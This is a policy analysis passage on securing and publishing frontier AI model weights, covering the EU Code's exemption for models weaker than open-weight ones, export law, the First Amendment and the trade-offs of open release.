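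The argument for letting developers publish weights they must otherwise secure is that a developer can assess the risk before deciding to publish. A thief may take the weights before the developer has finished its tests, which might have led it to decide against release. The stolen version might also be unfinished and lack safety training. And theft can give one attacker a secret advantage, while publication gives defenders the model too and lets them know that attackers have it.

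This defence works only if the assessment is real. In the earlier comparison of security levels, Cedar justified SL4 by assuming that a theft would cost everyone else $10 billion. If publishing the weights would do as much harm, Cedar would be paying $150 million a year more for SL4 than for SL3 to avoid a small chance of a loss that it then caused deliberately.

Cedar may have removed dangerous data from the version it is publishing, or software companies may have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit. The benefits to the public may also exceed $10 billion. An auditor should read the Security Goal alongside the case for publication and ask which of these is true. If none is, at least one of the two documents is wrong.

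One objection to ending the security duty when a model's weights are published is that this may reward companies for publishing. But a company that publishes all its models saves only part of the cost of security, because it still has to guard each new model during training and testing, and it is usually training the next model by the time it publishes one. It also gives up much of the income from selling access, because other companies can offer the same model.

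The incentive to publish is stronger for a company that is about to miss a security target. If Cedar cannot reach SL4 in time, publishing the weights would be cheaper than delaying its training run and would end its duty to secure them. Measure 4.2 should stop a signatory from doing this, since a model too dangerous to keep at SL3 is also too dangerous to publish. In the states, only the developer's own framework could prevent it. Requiring a new risk assessment before anyone publishes a frontier model's weights would remove most of this problem.

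### Security before an intended release

A developer that has decided to publish its weights still has reasons to guard them until release. Cloud companies and makers of the chips and software that run models often want early copies so that the model works well at launch. Both leaks that RAND counted began with people the developer had given access to. If ten partners each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% (1 − 0.99^10).

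A leak the day before publication does little extra harm, but it does much more if the developer is still testing the model and might have decided against publishing. Cedar should therefore finish the assessment before it sends the real weights to anyone outside. Until then, most partners can test speed and memory use on a stand-in with the same architecture and random weights, though they cannot use it to judge the quality of the model's answers.

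Cedar can send an encrypted file to partners that need it for launch day but not for testing, then send them the key on the day. For partners that need the file earlier, Cedar can make different tiny changes to a few weights in each copy, which would identify the source of a leak. Each marked copy then has its own hash, so the registry needs a separate entry for each.

The Code's examples of safety measures include staged access, in which a developer first gives the model to vetted users or withholds the weights for a time. Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July 2026. When Dubach tried the model on 19 July (*I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, 2026), the weights were still private, and Moonshot had promised to publish them by 27 July.

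During such a period the developer can see from its logs how people misuse the model, but the logs don't show the full danger because these users cannot retrain the model. Cedar would have to do the retraining itself, with as much skill and money as it expects a real attacker to have. It should also avoid announcing a publication date before it has the results, since a public promise makes it harder to decide against publishing.

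### The exemption for models weaker than an open-weight one

The Code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, because a better one is free. The exemption also compensates for the AI Act's low compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a statement accompanying the Code, its chairs said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

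None of the three state laws has such an exemption. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the unreleased weights of all its frontier models, including models that an open-weight model has overtaken.

#### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in overall capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

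Other general measures show a slightly longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have changed since then.

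Even within cybersecurity, how a model compares with closed models depends on the test. AISI found that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short, narrow tasks as a closed model from February 2026, but on long attacks against simulated networks it performed only as well as one from November 2025.

Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Laboratories also have to secure the weights of models they have not yet released, and those models' lead over open-weight models is probably longer than the published gaps.

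#### What "inferior" should mean

Suppose Cedar has three older models, each of which matched the best closed models of its month both overall and in cybersecurity. In December 2026, the best open-weight models match the closed models of early September overall, but only those of March or April in cybersecurity.

| Cedar's model | Compared overall | Compared on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Inferior | Inferior |
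| June 2026 | Inferior | Superior |
| October 2026 | Superior | Superior |

The June model is the difficult case. If overall capability determines whether the Code's protections still apply, Cedar may stop applying them to this model, even though it is better at hacking than any model a criminal can download.

Cedar would have an even wider choice if it could pick individual tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35. A developer that chose the right test could call almost any leading model inferior.

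The better reading is that a model is inferior only if the open-weight model is stronger in every capability that could make a theft dangerous. The commitment is meant to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and a model that writes poor essays but can hack into banks would still be dangerous if stolen. The Code uses the same method elsewhere. Signatories may do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but only if it scores no higher on either general tests or tests specific to the risk, with a margin for measurement error. Cedar could reply that the drafters knew how to write a detailed test and left it out of the exemption. That is a fair point about the wording, but Cedar's reading would let a model lose its protection because of abilities unrelated to the danger.

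Under the glossary, such comparisons are between single versions of models. One downloadable model therefore has to beat Cedar's on all the relevant counts, and Cedar cannot combine Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability with GLM-5.3's hacking ability. This may be slightly too strict, since a criminal could download both. Cedar must also compare each of its own versions separately, so the exemption might cover its ordinary chatbot but not a version fine-tuned to find software flaws.

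A theft could also trigger the exemption. If criminals stole the world's strongest model and posted it online, its parameters would be publicly available, and every weaker model could qualify. Those weaker models might well be less valuable to steal as a result. But hosting sites might remove the file within hours, and a signatory should not drop its security measures because of a file that most people can no longer find.

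#### Whether the exemption removes the AI Act's own duty

The Code's exemption cannot override Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires adequate protection for every model with systemic risk, because the Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance and cannot amend the Act. The Act itself excuses developers of some free and open-source models from documentation duties, but not if those models have systemic risk.

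In practice, the exemption still reduces a developer's legal risk. How much protection is adequate depends on the risk, and theft poses little risk if a better model is free to download. The Commission also endorsed the Code as adequate, and the Act requires it to consider commitments made under a code when setting a fine. It would struggle to justify a large fine for the theft of a clearly inferior model.

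The rationale for the exemption applies only to theft, so the exemption is too broad where tampering is concerned. If Cedar's exempt model answers questions for ten million people, an intruder who alters it can harm those people no matter how good the free alternatives are. Whatever Cedar decides about encryption, it should keep checking the hashes of its exempt models and limiting who can change them.

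If Cedar thinks a model no longer belongs to the systemic-risk class, arguing that to the Commission is safer than relying on the exemption. If the Commission agreed, Cedar would be free of the statutory duty as well as the Code's.

Few companies will save much by using the exemption, because the storage and staff that protect an older model usually also protect the newest one, which is not exempt. The main danger is that a developer compares an older model with an open-weight model on the wrong test and then moves the older model to a cheaper, less secure system.

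### Federal review leaves out American open-weight models

On 4 August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies its framework for testing models before release. The framework asks companies to submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported the exemption for open-weight models. The framework is unpublished, so its exact coverage was still unclear in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed it as an open question.

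The exemption seems backwards, because a test before release is most valuable for a model the developer cannot withdraw afterwards. It has probably had little effect so far, since American open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year and may not have counted as state-of-the-art anyway. It would matter much more if an American company released the weights of a leading model. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. That seems right, and a voluntary test would be one of the lightest such duties.

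### How export law treats published weights

US export regulations generally do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is published, which includes posting it on a website that is open to everyone. The exclusion applies only if there are no restrictions on sharing the material further. Weights may not count as published if the developer approves each download individually or forbids users to share copies.

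Under export law, Cedar may need a licence on Monday to send its weights to one restricted company abroad, but on Tuesday it can post them publicly, and that company can download them along with everyone else. Unlike the EU Code, export law does not call for a risk assessment before Cedar posts the weights.

The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion. Since 2020, its regulations have controlled certain files for 3D-printing guns even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would have to take effect before publication. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls help only at the right chokepoints.

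According to an article in Just Security, the main drawback of export controls on open models is that developers would have to check who their users are to comply, which would end the open access that defines these models. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Whether the First Amendment protects publication

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get government permission before they speak. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether the amendment also protects weights.

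Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because they function mainly as instructions for machines. Programmers don't read weights to learn each other's ideas, as they do with source code. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

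Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be pure speech themselves because they are models of human expression. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It observes that a model's answers are often not communications from any human, since neither the developer nor the user may share the opinion that a chatbot gives, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

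If courts treat weights as pure speech, the government must show that a licensing law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If courts treat them as mainly functional, the government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would probably count as a compelling interest, so the dispute would be mostly about tailoring. A licence limited to models that have shown dangerous hacking ability in tests would have a reasonable chance of surviving under either standard. A licence for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be much harder to defend, because it would cover harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

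*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film in 1965, when it required censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. For weights, the government could have a fixed period to test a model, after which the developer could publish unless a judge agreed that the model was too dangerous. The deadline would also stop officials from blocking a release by never answering.

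Rules on guarding unpublished weights raise much less of a problem, since they do not stop a developer from publishing anything.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of openness point to what people do with models they control themselves. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Researchers can also study the inner workings of an open model without its developer's permission, and a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company.

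Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Restricting only American models would not keep capable models from attackers, since Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are both Chinese.

Supporters also have some evidence from experience so far. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that an open Mythos would have accelerated existing problems without causing a disaster.

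The case for restriction rests partly on experiments with the same model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the delay between when Firefox's developers publish a security fix in their code and when users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. That is the entire budget of an OC1 attacker, the weakest class on RAND's scale. Lambert notes that the attacker would still have to lure victims to a malicious website. But a developer that ran the model on its own servers could have noticed the attacker's work and closed the account.

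Defenders may also be slower to benefit. In a reply quoted by The Next Web, Papadatos, of the group SaferAI, said that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs do. A few quiet weeks are also weak evidence about weights that will circulate for years while people build better tools around them. Lambert largely kept to the original view but became less confident after a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026. It is unclear how many of those flaws were found with an open-weight model, so they do not settle the matter.

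The time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability matters to both sides. Suppose hospitals need four months to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after three months, the hospitals are exposed for one month. If it arrives after six and a half months, they have finished in time. If a thief posts the closed model's weights on launch day, they are exposed for all four months. Preserving this delay is the best reason to secure weights that will eventually be public, and a developer can also preserve it by choosing its publication date well.

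A developer may also have options between secrecy and immediate publication. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025) offers a taxonomy of "differential openness". *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues that technical safeguards, new standards and better-prepared societies could make open release safer. Cedar's model can break into well-defended networks, so Cedar should not publish it now. It could give software companies and hospitals early access, check after six months how many of the flaws they have fixed, and then reconsider release.
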